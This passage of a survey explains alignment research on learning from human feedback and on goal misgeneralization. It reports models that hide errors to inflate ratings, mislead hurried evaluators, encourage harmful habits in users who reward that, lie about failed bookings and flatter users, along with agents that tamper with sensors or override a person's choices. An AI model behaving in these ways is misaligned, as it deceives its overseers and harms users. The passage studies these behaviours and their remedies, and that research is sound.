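Training on human ratings usually treats a rating as a direct measure of how good the behaviour was, regardless of how much of it the rater saw. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what happens when the rater sees only part of the behaviour in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their main example, an assistant installs software on a user's computer and the rater reads the log. Installing the graphics drivers earns a reward of 1, and then installing CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics cards, earns another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA loses 5. The assistant can use a setting that hides error messages, but a hidden failure loses a further r because people dislike being misled.

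If the log mentions only the drivers, the rater can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or failed at CUDA and hid the error. A rater who suspects a hidden failure with probability p values this log at 1 − p(5 + r), while a visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the error therefore gets a better rating whenever

p < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, hiding is discouraged only if the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 83%. At 50%, the rater values a hidden failure at −2, though its true value is −5. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the assistant gets higher ratings than the best policy would and makes the rater overestimate it by more than the best policy would.

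Very suspicious raters cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing correctly, so the assistant should stop after the drivers, for a true reward of 1. A rater who is 90% suspicious would see the resulting log and estimate the reward at −4.4. An openly logged attempt has an average reward of −2.5, which the rater estimates correctly. Training therefore produces an assistant that attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, in which the assistant gives up true reward to stop the rater from underestimating it. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and if training on ratings and training on the true reward favour entirely different policies, the policy trained on ratings has at least one of these two faults.

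One response is to include the rater's limited view in the model of how people choose. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four settings where standard training had failed. It led to the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the ratings didn't contain the necessary information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant chose to hide errors, so comparisons can't show how much the person would mind the hiding when the installation succeeds. The method also requires knowing what raters believe about what they can't see.

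Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a similar effect with real people. They trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards designed to resemble human judgement. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because people who check programs tend to write only a few simple ones. Then 35 hired readers had three minutes to check each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to check each program. Training barely improved correctness, but people approved of the programs 14.3 percentage points more often. With one of the two reward models used for the questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. For programs, it rose by 18 points. The time limits presumably made the checkers easier to fool, but people who rate outputs on a large scale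 are also hurried.

### Users who reward bad advice

A model that learns from its users' ratings can also learn which users will approve of what, though it doesn't choose who writes to it, as the child chooses a parent. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from simulated users, using about 128,000 opening prompts across four kinds of conversation. In each round, the model learned to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of its conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth.

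In the therapy conversations, some simulated users gave high ratings when the model encouraged harmful habits such as gambling or drug use, while the others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits and to treat everyone else properly. At first, these users' profiles described them as easily influenced. The model learned the pattern even faster when the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour.

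In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to find out during the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded them and in 20% of conversations with the others. Even a model that maximises ratings would make some of these mistakes. If encouragement gains 2 points with one kind of user and loses 4 with the other, it raises the expected rating whenever the model is more than two-thirds sure that the user is the first kind.

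The countermeasures worked only in part. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful therapy replies but improved the model's scores on tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. Without those examples, the model trained with 2% of users rewarding encouragement had scored the same as the original model on these tests. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a setting where the assistant's booking tool always failed, this stopped the assistant from lying that it had made the booking, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

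All of these users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the setups were unrealistic. The results show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it would happen with real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a milder case in a deployed product. An update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward, and the model began to flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The small group of users who tried the update before its release liked it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt something was off. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company thinks the ratings probably contributed, but the update included several other changes, so it is uncertain how much of the effect came from the ratings.

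Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it. So it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, such as the convincing wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' study.

In these experiments, the model exploits people's ratings without changing what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers agents that can also change what people want. It extends the Markov decision process so that the person's reward function can change from one step to the next, partly because of the agent's actions. The person may then come to approve of an action they would have rejected earlier, and existing training methods can reward the agent for causing this change. A counterfactual rule could tie the agent to what the person would have wanted without its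 influence, but the designer would have to decide which influences to exclude, and people also change their minds for good reasons.

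## Separating what a person wants from the mistakes they make

An agent can also get a person's goal wrong by misreading what it sees, even without influencing anyone. Suppose Nora says she wants to eat less cake but eats a slice every afternoon. She might really want the cake, or she might want to be healthier and give in each time. An assistant that orders her groceries has to decide which explanation is right.

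Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how much her behaviour could ever reveal about this. They describe a person by two parts. The reward function R is what she wants, and the planner p is how she turns wants into actions, including all her biases and lapses. Together they produce her policy π, so p(R) = π. The assistant sees only the policy, and many planner-reward pairs produce the same one. Here are four:

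| Reading of Nora | What she wants | How she plans | What the assistant should buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | cake | picks what she wants most | plenty of cake |
| Anti-rational | no cake | always picks what she wants least | no cake |
| Habit | nothing | eats cake whatever she wants | anything |
| Tempted | to eat less cake | plans well until cake is within reach | no cake, or only a little |

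Most people would choose the fourth reading. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the first three degenerate. Nora's remark about eating less doesn't rule them out, because talking is behaviour too. She might be a rational cake lover who says it to please her doctor, or she might say it simply out of habit.

### Any reward function fits

More data would not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict what Nora would do in every situation, but the observer still can't rule out any reward function. Suppose Nora's only wish is to collect stamps. A planner that ignores the reward it is given and always outputs her actual behaviour would still have her eating a slice of cake every afternoon. The same planner is consistent with any other wish, which proves the no-free-lunch result that, without assumptions about the planner,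 behaviour puts no limit on what the reward could be.

An assistant in this position can't protect itself by being careful. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, which implies that for every policy the assistant could follow,

worst-case regret ≥ ½ × the largest regret any policy could have

Suppose buying cake is worth 1 to Nora and not buying it is worth −1, or the other way round. A wrong choice then has a regret of 2, which is the reward lost compared with the right choice. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1 in either case, and no other rule has a lower average regret in its worst case.

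### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. To make this precise, Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit. A planner that ignores its input looks contrived, so one might expect such a prior to reject it. The proof that it doesn't has three steps:

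1. Take the shortest program for any pair that fits. Applying the planner to the reward gives Nora's policy, so a program for her policy needs only a few more bits.
2. Build the degenerate pairs from the policy. For the habit reading, the planner outputs the policy and the reward is zero. For the rational reading, whatever action the policy takes earns 1, every other action earns 0, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The anti-rational reading puts a minus sign on both the planner and the reward.
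3. Each of these constructions adds only a few bits. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest pair that fits, where c is a small constant.

If the shortest pair that explains Nora's behavior takes a million bits and c is 100, the explanation "she wants whatever she does" takes at most 1,000,100 bits.

The proof assumes a programming language in which these constructions are short, and in ordinary languages they take a few lines. But if someone invented a language that wrote the tempted reading as a single character and required enormous programs for everything else, simplicity would favour the tempted reading. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, though there is no accepted definition of a reasonable language.

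Every pair of planner and reward also has a counterpart of similar length, in which the signs of both are reversed. The tempted Nora's counterpart behaves exactly as she does, but wants as much cake as possible and works against this goal until cake is within reach.

So simplicity can't favour the tempted reading by much. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that it counts against that reading, because a sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones. A sensible pair has to specify how large each mistake is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs don't need this detail, because Nora makes no mistakes on the rational and habit readings and only mistakes on the anti-rational one. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake,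 and some change their minds after hearing an argument. If several sensible pairs fit the same behaviour, singling one out takes extra information.

This part of the argument is weaker. Suppose Nora's brain does weigh up her wants and then give in to temptation. The shortest program for her behaviour might then work the same way, so the details about her mistakes would take no extra bits. The degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, since they would have to contain that program. Ten extra bits would make them about a thousand times less probable. But a difference this small depends on the programming language. In one that describes people as minimising a cost function, the negative twin might be shorter. Simplicity could give the right answer, but nobody has shown that it does, and an assistant could not check.

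Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time doesn't exclude the habit reading, which runs as fast as the policy. Penalising only complicated rewards favours a reward of zero, and penalising only complicated planners favours the rational reading. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex still allows a reading in which Nora acts out of habit on some days and wants whatever she does on the others.

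### When the planner is known

If the observer knows how Nora plans, the remaining ambiguity is much milder. Skalse and colleagues give a test for whether it matters. They group the reward functions that fit the data equally well. The ambiguity is harmless if every function in a group gives the same result in the intended use.

Suppose Nora reliably prefers fruit to toast and toast to cake. The assistant can then choose between any two of them. But if a café offers either toast or a surprise that is equally likely to be fruit or cake, the assistant also needs to know how much better fruit is than toast, and error-free comparisons don't reveal this. In a fixed environment, though, most of the kinds of data Skalse and colleagues studied are enough to find an optimal policy.

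A changed environment is harder. The earlier example of the worse jug involved rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related problem for rewards that depend only on the present state and action. Suppose Nora's short way home passes a bakery that is open one day in five. An observer might wrongly add 1.8 to the reward for taking the short way and subtract 10 from everything she does at the open bakery. With a discount rate of 0.9, the errors cancel:

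1.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 0

The wrong reward function therefore predicts the same behaviour as the right one. If the bakery starts opening every day, the total becomes 1.8 − 0.9 × 10 = −7.2, and the assistant may needlessly send Nora the long way round.

This error is potential shaping averaged over the old chance that the bakery is open. If the reward can depend on the next state, the observer can instead add 9 each time Nora reaches the open bakery, which cancels the later penalty however often the bakery opens. This kind of shaping is therefore harmless in a new environment if the discount rate stays the same, but allowing rewards to depend on the next state brings back the ambiguity about the jug.

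Economists often deal with this by assuming they know the reward for one action in each state, for instance that doing nothing is worth zero. If they also know the discount rate and how the environment responds to actions, they can work out the other rewards. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, the model still fits past behaviour perfectly but may mispredict behaviour after a change. They also point out that setting each action's reward to the logarithm of how often the person takes it always fits, which is a noisy version of assuming that "she wants whatever she does".

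Cao and colleagues showed that watching someone in sufficiently different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity. But the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe would remain, because their observer already knows what Nora would do in every environment.

### Assuming that people choose well

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer can't separate wants from mistakes using behaviour alone, and also needs normative assumptions about what counts as each. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree on them. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people are roughly rational, which can work well. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps learned a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16–24%. The assumption is plausible for drivers, who get a lot of practice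 at choosing routes and soon find out when they have chosen badly.

An agent that makes this assumption about Nora would fill her kitchen with cake. A narrower assumption is that she chooses well at certain times. The shopping list she writes every Sunday never includes cake. An observer who trusts the list will conclude that she gives in to temptation when she eats cake in the afternoons. Another might trust her afternoon choices and conclude that on Sundays she underestimates how much she enjoys cake. Both observers can predict what she writes and what she eats equally well.

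An observer who knows a person's bias can sometimes learn more about what she wants than if she were rational. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole regardless of which reward is larger, so her choice doesn't show which one that is. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

An assistant that misjudges Nora's biases can do serious harm, because if it considers her irrational, it has a reason to take decisions away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent that is sure of a person's reward function gains by replacing that person's imperfect policy with an optimal one, if it has the power. If Nora loves cake but the assistant treats this as a weakness, it might lock the cake away. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes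 that nobody can realistically eliminate wrong models of people, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Researchers can try to improve the model of the person by adding known biases by hand or by learning the planner from data (*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested learning the planner in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough by itself, since the negative twin also plans consistently. So they also assumed either that researchers know what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

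They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator in mazes with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One kind planned perfectly, and five had biases. For example, the "naive" demonstrator sets out for a large reward but stops at a smaller one on the way, much as Nora does with cake. The other six were noisy versions of the first six.

A neural network served as the planner. In the first method, the researchers trained it on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then fixed the network and adjusted the rewards for 1,000 other demonstrations until its output matched those demonstrations. In the second method, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then trained the network and the rewards together on the demonstrations. The table shows how much true reward a perfect planner collects when it pursues the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

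| Demonstrator | Network, assumes perfect planning | Network, assumes noisy rationality | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, near-optimal start | Exact planner, assumes near-perfect planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Noisily rational | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive and noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
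| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. But Shah and colleagues stress that the network plans only approximately, and that this hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. Their figures support this only for demonstrators without noise. With those demonstrators, the exact planner did best even when the demonstrator was biased, probably because finding the best square is usually enough. With a noisily rational demonstrator, the exact planner collected less than 9%.

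The most informative test left out the near-optimal start. The network then predicted 62–73% of demonstrators' actions correctly, up from 56–64%, even in mazes with new wall layouts. But acting on the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. This is the no-free-lunch result in practice, since a model can predict what someone will do in new surroundings and still be wrong about what they want.

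Real people are harder to study this way, because researchers seldom know what they want. Sport is an exception. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that the players wanted to win, then inferred what they believed about their serves. For Nora, the researchers would need tasks in which her goal is obvious and she makes the same kind of mistake. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so someone who plays chess impulsively may not eat impulsively.

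### What people say about their own errors

What Nora says about her own mistakes is also evidence. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a result about when such statements are needed. Suppose two worlds produce the same records of a person but call for different actions. A procedure that uses only the records must behave the same way in both. If it buys cake with probability 0.7, it is right 70% of the time in the world where Nora wants cake and at most 30% of the time in the other. Any such procedure is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, and more records of the same kind don't help. A reliable statement from Nora about what she wants can settle the matter, and so can an experiment.

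The assistant cannot easily tell which statements are reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's answers about their values change with the order of the questions, and that people overlook some of their own biases. The assistant therefore needs a rule, such as trusting only what Nora says repeatedly when there is no cake in sight. This rule is another normative assumption, but Nora can read it and object.

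Even if we could look inside a person's brain, we would still need assumptions to separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who stays in a hand against a confident opponent. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she is likely to win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. If she were a computer program, the code would show which estimate she uses, as long as the names in it mean what they appear to mean. A brain has no such labels, so someone would have to decide what its parts represent.

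### Someone who is still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience. Suppose Nora has just started a new job and hasn't yet discovered that she feels better after the canteen's fruit than after its cake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied two assumptions, and how much an observer can learn from Nora's choices depends on which one is true of her.

If Nora's average loss per choice merely shrinks towards zero, the observer can guess that she prefers whatever she chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on this guess loses at most 1 more in total than her own choices do. But the observer can't tell how strong her preference is, because she might always take fruit even if she liked everything equally.

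If she is instead noisily rational about estimates that converge to the truth, the observer can count her choices and calculate

value of fruit − value of cake = temperature × log(times she chose fruit / times she chose cake)

Suppose fruit is truly worth 1 more and her temperature is 0.5. For the first 100 snacks she thinks the two are equally good and picks each half the time. After that she knows the truth and picks fruit 88% of the time. The formula gives a difference of about 0.84 after 1,000 snacks and about 0.98 after 10,000, because her early ignorance and chance variation in her choices matter less as the number of snacks grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for learners who face many different situations, giving less weight to the rare ones. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that some method can also reproduce the learner's eventual choice probabilities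 with a similar guarantee.

The observer has to know the temperature, and the method works only for mistakes that Nora eventually corrects. If she never stops choosing cake 70% of the time, the formula gives cake a value 0.42 higher than fruit, whatever she writes on her shopping list. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that noisy rationality doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, and leave more realistic learners to future work.

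## Coin or right-hand wall: generating rival goals in CoinRun

Nora's goals are hard to infer from her behaviour because it mixes what she wants with the mistakes she makes. But an agent can learn the wrong goal even if nobody makes a mistake and the reward function is correct in every situation the agent meets in training. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts on the left, dodges monsters and other obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin, which is worth 10.

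In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the monsters and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

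This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It is more worrying than an agent forgetting how to jump, because a competent agent can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from reward hacking, because the CoinRun agent scores badly even on the reward function it trained with.

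In training, the agent always reached the coin and the right-hand end together, so points for either would have taught it the same behaviour. The owner who walks around the rug creates the same ambiguity, because they may only like the window. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But a designer has to know which feature to vary, since CoinRun's program-generated levels already had very different layouts and this did not help.

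### What the agent was pursuing

A policy that runs to the right might be pursuing a goal or merely repeating a habit. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the behaviour:

P(behaviour | agent) = sum over R of P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

P(behaviour | device) = sum over d of P(behaviour | d) × P(d)

Here R is a reward function the policy might be pursuing, and d is a fixed rule for choosing actions. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the policy earns little reward in the new situation and the first probability is higher. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being an agent, while one that got stuck had about a 7% probability. The same calculation gives a posterior over the policy's possible goals, as in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, but with the trained agent in place of a person.

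The sums are too large to compute for CoinRun, so the researchers ran experiments instead. They trained the agent with PPO, which uses a policy to pick actions and a critic to estimate future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept moving to the right in all 114 cases. A policy that sought the states the critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. So although the reward was for reaching the coin, the critic gave high ratings to the wall and the policy was just to move right.

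Agents learned substitute goals in other tasks too. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where keys were scarce, and when they became plentiful it went out of its way to collect them all, although it could use only half. The agent picked up keys more often than it opened chests, which probably made collecting keys the easier goal to learn.

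### When features come apart

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) places CoinRun in a wider class of problems. Most human concepts refer to features that usually occur together. Before the twentieth century, for example, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unconsciousness and the decay of the brain followed. Surgeons then learned to stop a patient's heart and replace it, so a police AI that used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

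The breakdown of a concept when the world changes, or when an agent's model of the world changes, is model splintering. Concept extrapolation extends the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Both have a special name when the concept is a goal:

| | Any feature or concept | A goal or reward function |
|---|---|---|
| The old definition breaks down | model splintering | value splintering |
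| The agent extends it to the new situation | concept extrapolation | value extrapolation |

Suppose an AI system is rewarded for low carbon dioxide readings from a network of sensors. As long as it can lower the readings only by reducing emissions, low readings mean cleaner air. Once it learns to tamper with the sensors, it can get low readings without changing the air. This new ability splinters the goal, even though nothing else in the world has changed. Successful value extrapolation would lead the system to keep pursuing cleaner air.

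It isn't always clear what counts as success. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP interview by Daniel Filan, Armstrong says that some concepts have one obvious successor and others have several. A car in a new colour is still a car, but the old idea of temperature has led both to a precise quantity in physics and to the study of how warm people feel.

### Weighing hypotheses and generating them

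The Bayesian agents in earlier sections can change how probable a reward hypothesis is, but they can't add one that was missing from the start. Armstrong tells AXRP that having a prior is "a bit of a cheat". He thinks it is harder to get the right hypothesis among the candidates than to choose it from them. If an AI trained on videos of happy people is unsure whether to produce more such videos or to make actual people happy, he thinks most of the problem is already solved.

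The lava that Alice forgot is an example of reward uncertainty because no training map can determine its weight in the reward. It is also an example of splintering because the quickest route on Alice's maps was always safe, but on a map with lava it may not be.

Where lava had its own indicator feature, the right hypothesis was available from the start, and the robot only had to act cautiously. The robot that saw only colours would first have had to construct a new feature, which concept extrapolation is meant to do.

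### Diversify and Disambiguate

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a way to generate rival hypotheses for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Suppose every cow in the labelled pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can get them all right by looking at the animal or by looking at the background. The method, DivDis, also uses unlabelled pictures from the setting where the classifier will work, including cows on sand and camels on grass. It works as follows:

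1. A single neural network has several outputs, called heads, which share most of the network but make separate predictions. Every head learns to label the training pictures correctly.
2. At the same time, training pushes the heads' predictions on the unlabelled pictures to be statistically independent of one another.
3. The program finds the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, a person labels a few of them, and the program keeps the head that gets the most right.

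The first two steps minimise one combined loss:

errors on labelled pictures + λ₁ × mutual information between heads + λ₂ × deviation from the expected share of each label

The last term stops a head from giving every new picture the same label, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the added terms. Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. Suppose the four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the new pictures. A head that uses the animal and a head that uses the background then agree on half of them, so neither answer helps predict the other, and their mutual information is 0 bits. Two heads that both use the background share 1 bit. So do a background head and a head that always gives the opposite answer. The method trains heads to be independent because a head that reverses another's answers still relies on the same feature.

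Ordinary ensembles don't produce this variety. Lee and colleagues trained two networks separately on photographs in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. In testing, the networks were right 34.8% of the time on the combination of bird and background they handled worst. Using labels to choose the better network raised this only to 36.0%, whereas DivDis reached 82.4%. Separately trained networks tend to learn the same easy feature, much as the reward models in an ensemble all favoured lists. With only four labels from the new setting, DivDis also beat two other methods that used 128.

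The unlabelled data determine which hypotheses the method finds. On AXRP, Armstrong gives the example of images with one digit above another, either two zeros labelled "zero" or two ones labelled "one". People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but every curve in the image also predicts the label. If the new images pair zeros with ones, the useful distinction is between the upper and lower digits. If they instead combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the useful distinction is between different features.

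Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that this dependence is also a weakness. DivDis works best when the true feature and the misleading one agree on half of the unlabelled examples, because they are independent only at that rate. A rival method, D-BAT, makes its second hypothesis contradict the first wherever it can, so it works best when the two features never agree. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when these conditions were not met. It fell by up to 20 points when the second-best network design or pretraining was used instead of the best, and having more than two hypotheses brought no meaningful improvement.

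So a designer who uses DivDis doesn't have to name the misleading feature, but does have to collect data with roughly the right proportion of cases where that feature and the true one lead to different predictions. If the right hypothesis is still missing, more labelling in the last step can't recover it.

### The ACE agent

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the same two stages to reinforcement learning in *CoinRun* with a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). For comparison, they trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end.

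The ACE agent also began on levels of this kind, where it learned which situations gave reward. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins. It moved mainly to the right, saved images from the first 50 steps and received no reward. The algorithm compared these images with the agent's earlier experience and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.

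The researchers tried two ways of using the candidate rewards. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of both. In the other version, a person could look at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and pick the one that showed the intended goal. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward. The baseline was a simple program that made random moves to the right.

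| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Lead over the baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The baseline does well because the coin is often in its path. The standard agent's small lead probably comes from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it did not seek the coin. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back to get the coin. The prudent agent did fairly well without human help, presumably because an agent in CoinRun can often reach both the coin and the wall; an average is less useful when the goals conflict.

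With 50,000 test levels, the margin of error from the choice of levels is well under one percentage point, so that choice does not explain the gaps between the agents. But Armstrong and colleagues give only one figure per agent, with no indication of how much the results vary between training runs. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent also practised on levels like those in the test. Training another agent on such levels, with the right-hand end as its reward, would have shown how much of the gain came from practice alone. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, either from lack of skill or because its learned reward was inaccurate.

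A larger problem is that the algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't check how it arrived at exactly these two hypotheses, or how much prior knowledge of the coin and the wall shaped its design. CoinRun is also an easy case, because both goals are visible on the screen and the new levels differ from the old ones mainly in where the coin is. The best result needed one bit of feedback from a person who could recognise the right goal at a glance. Still, the agent received no reward in the new levels, whereas Langosco and colleagues' remedy of moving some coins in training requires a correct reward in every level with a moved coin.

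### Asking about an abstract concept

Armstrong tells the AXRP podcast that asking a human is a stopgap for current systems and won't work in the end. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has pointed out one reason. An image classifier can show a person two pictures, but a more advanced AI might find that one obscure abstract concept in its model of the world no longer coincides with another. Byrnes doesn't know how anyone would write code to ask a person about that.

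The AI could use its own intelligence to work out how to ask. But it would do so only if it already wanted to find out what the person wants, so asking could no longer protect people from a fault in that motivation. Carey's robot with the sign error had a similar fault, since it was certain of the thing that people needed to correct.

Ruling out absurd hypotheses is also a problem. Filan points out that the record of Bitcoin transactions is longer almost every day than ever before. Someone who has always wanted a high bank balance might, in principle, want a low one once the record reaches a certain length, and no past behaviour could rule this out. An agent that averaged these two opposite goals would be left with no goal.

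Armstrong replies that nothing in people's behaviour suggests such a reversal, that a reversal would make the goal more complicated, and that people would say they don't want their values to flip for no reason. He adds that many arbitrary changes would cancel out, because a goal that suddenly reverses is no more plausible than one that suddenly doubles in strength. These reasons are sensible, but as Filan suggests, they amount to a kind of prior, a view about which goals are probable before the evidence arrives. So concept extrapolation still needs a prior over ways of extending a concept, and that prior has to include the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann called for.

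In CoinRun, model splintering largely coincides with underspecification, the machine-learning term for training data that many different models fit equally well. Langosco and colleagues use this older term. The two differ in timing, because underspecification is a property of the training data and exists before anyone moves the coin, while splintering happens when the coin moves.

The newer term adds most when the agent's model of the world changes so much that the new concept could not be expressed in the old model. Armstrong's example is mass, which physicists had to redefine when relativity replaced Newton's theory. DivDis and ACE have not been tested on this kind of change, because the features they had to separate were already visible in the images.

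### Practising where the goals differ

Another approach is to find situations that separate the goals while the agent is still in training. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 for this in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in or near the top right corner of a maze. After 50 million steps, they paused training, showed the language model 300 examples of the mouse's behaviour and asked how the training might go wrong. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. It generated this rival hypothesis from a description of the task, without the unlabelled examples that DivDis needs.

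GPT-4 suggested varying the cheese's position, so the researchers recorded 158 runs in mazes with cheese anywhere and had GPT-4 compare them in pairs. They trained a reward model on its answers, then used that model to train the mouse for another 25 million steps in the original mazes. The ten settings differed in how far from the corner the cheese could be in training, and in seven of them the mouse then did better in new mazes.

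The method brought no gain when the cheese had always been exactly in the corner. The mouse practised only in mazes where running to the corner always got the cheese, so even a perfect reward model gave it no reason to change. The ACE agent avoided this problem by practising on the new levels.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a few informative levels may not be enough either. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and lies away from the corner in 1% of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns about 0.99 on average, and a perfect mouse earns 1. Real training stops near the optimum, and if it can stop within 0.01 of the optimum, it can produce the mouse that always runs to the corner. The paper proves that, in general, this can happen whenever the share of levels that distinguish the goals is no larger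 than the error training tolerates.

They propose training against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest. For the mouse that runs to the corner, those are the mazes with cheese elsewhere, where its regret is 1 rather than 0.01. A policy within 0.01 of the lowest possible worst-case regret can't ignore the cheese. They prove that such a policy is also within 0.01 of the best possible under any other mixture of the available levels.

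In experiments, ordinary training on random levels made agents pursue the right goal only when about 10% of levels separated the goals in two of three maze tasks, and about 1% in the third. The best adversary made agents pursue the right goal in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. But it used a program that calculated the highest possible score in each level, and designers seldom have such a program. With a more practical estimate of that score, the same kind of adversary did worse than ordinary training on the task with keys and chests. An adversary also can't use levels that separate the goals if it never encounters them, unless it can create them by editing others.

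Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels too, but acknowledge that this may be false in practice. Alice's reward function has no penalty for lava, so driving through lava incurs no regret under it, and an adversary would have no reason to pick maps with lava.

### Which goal an agent learns

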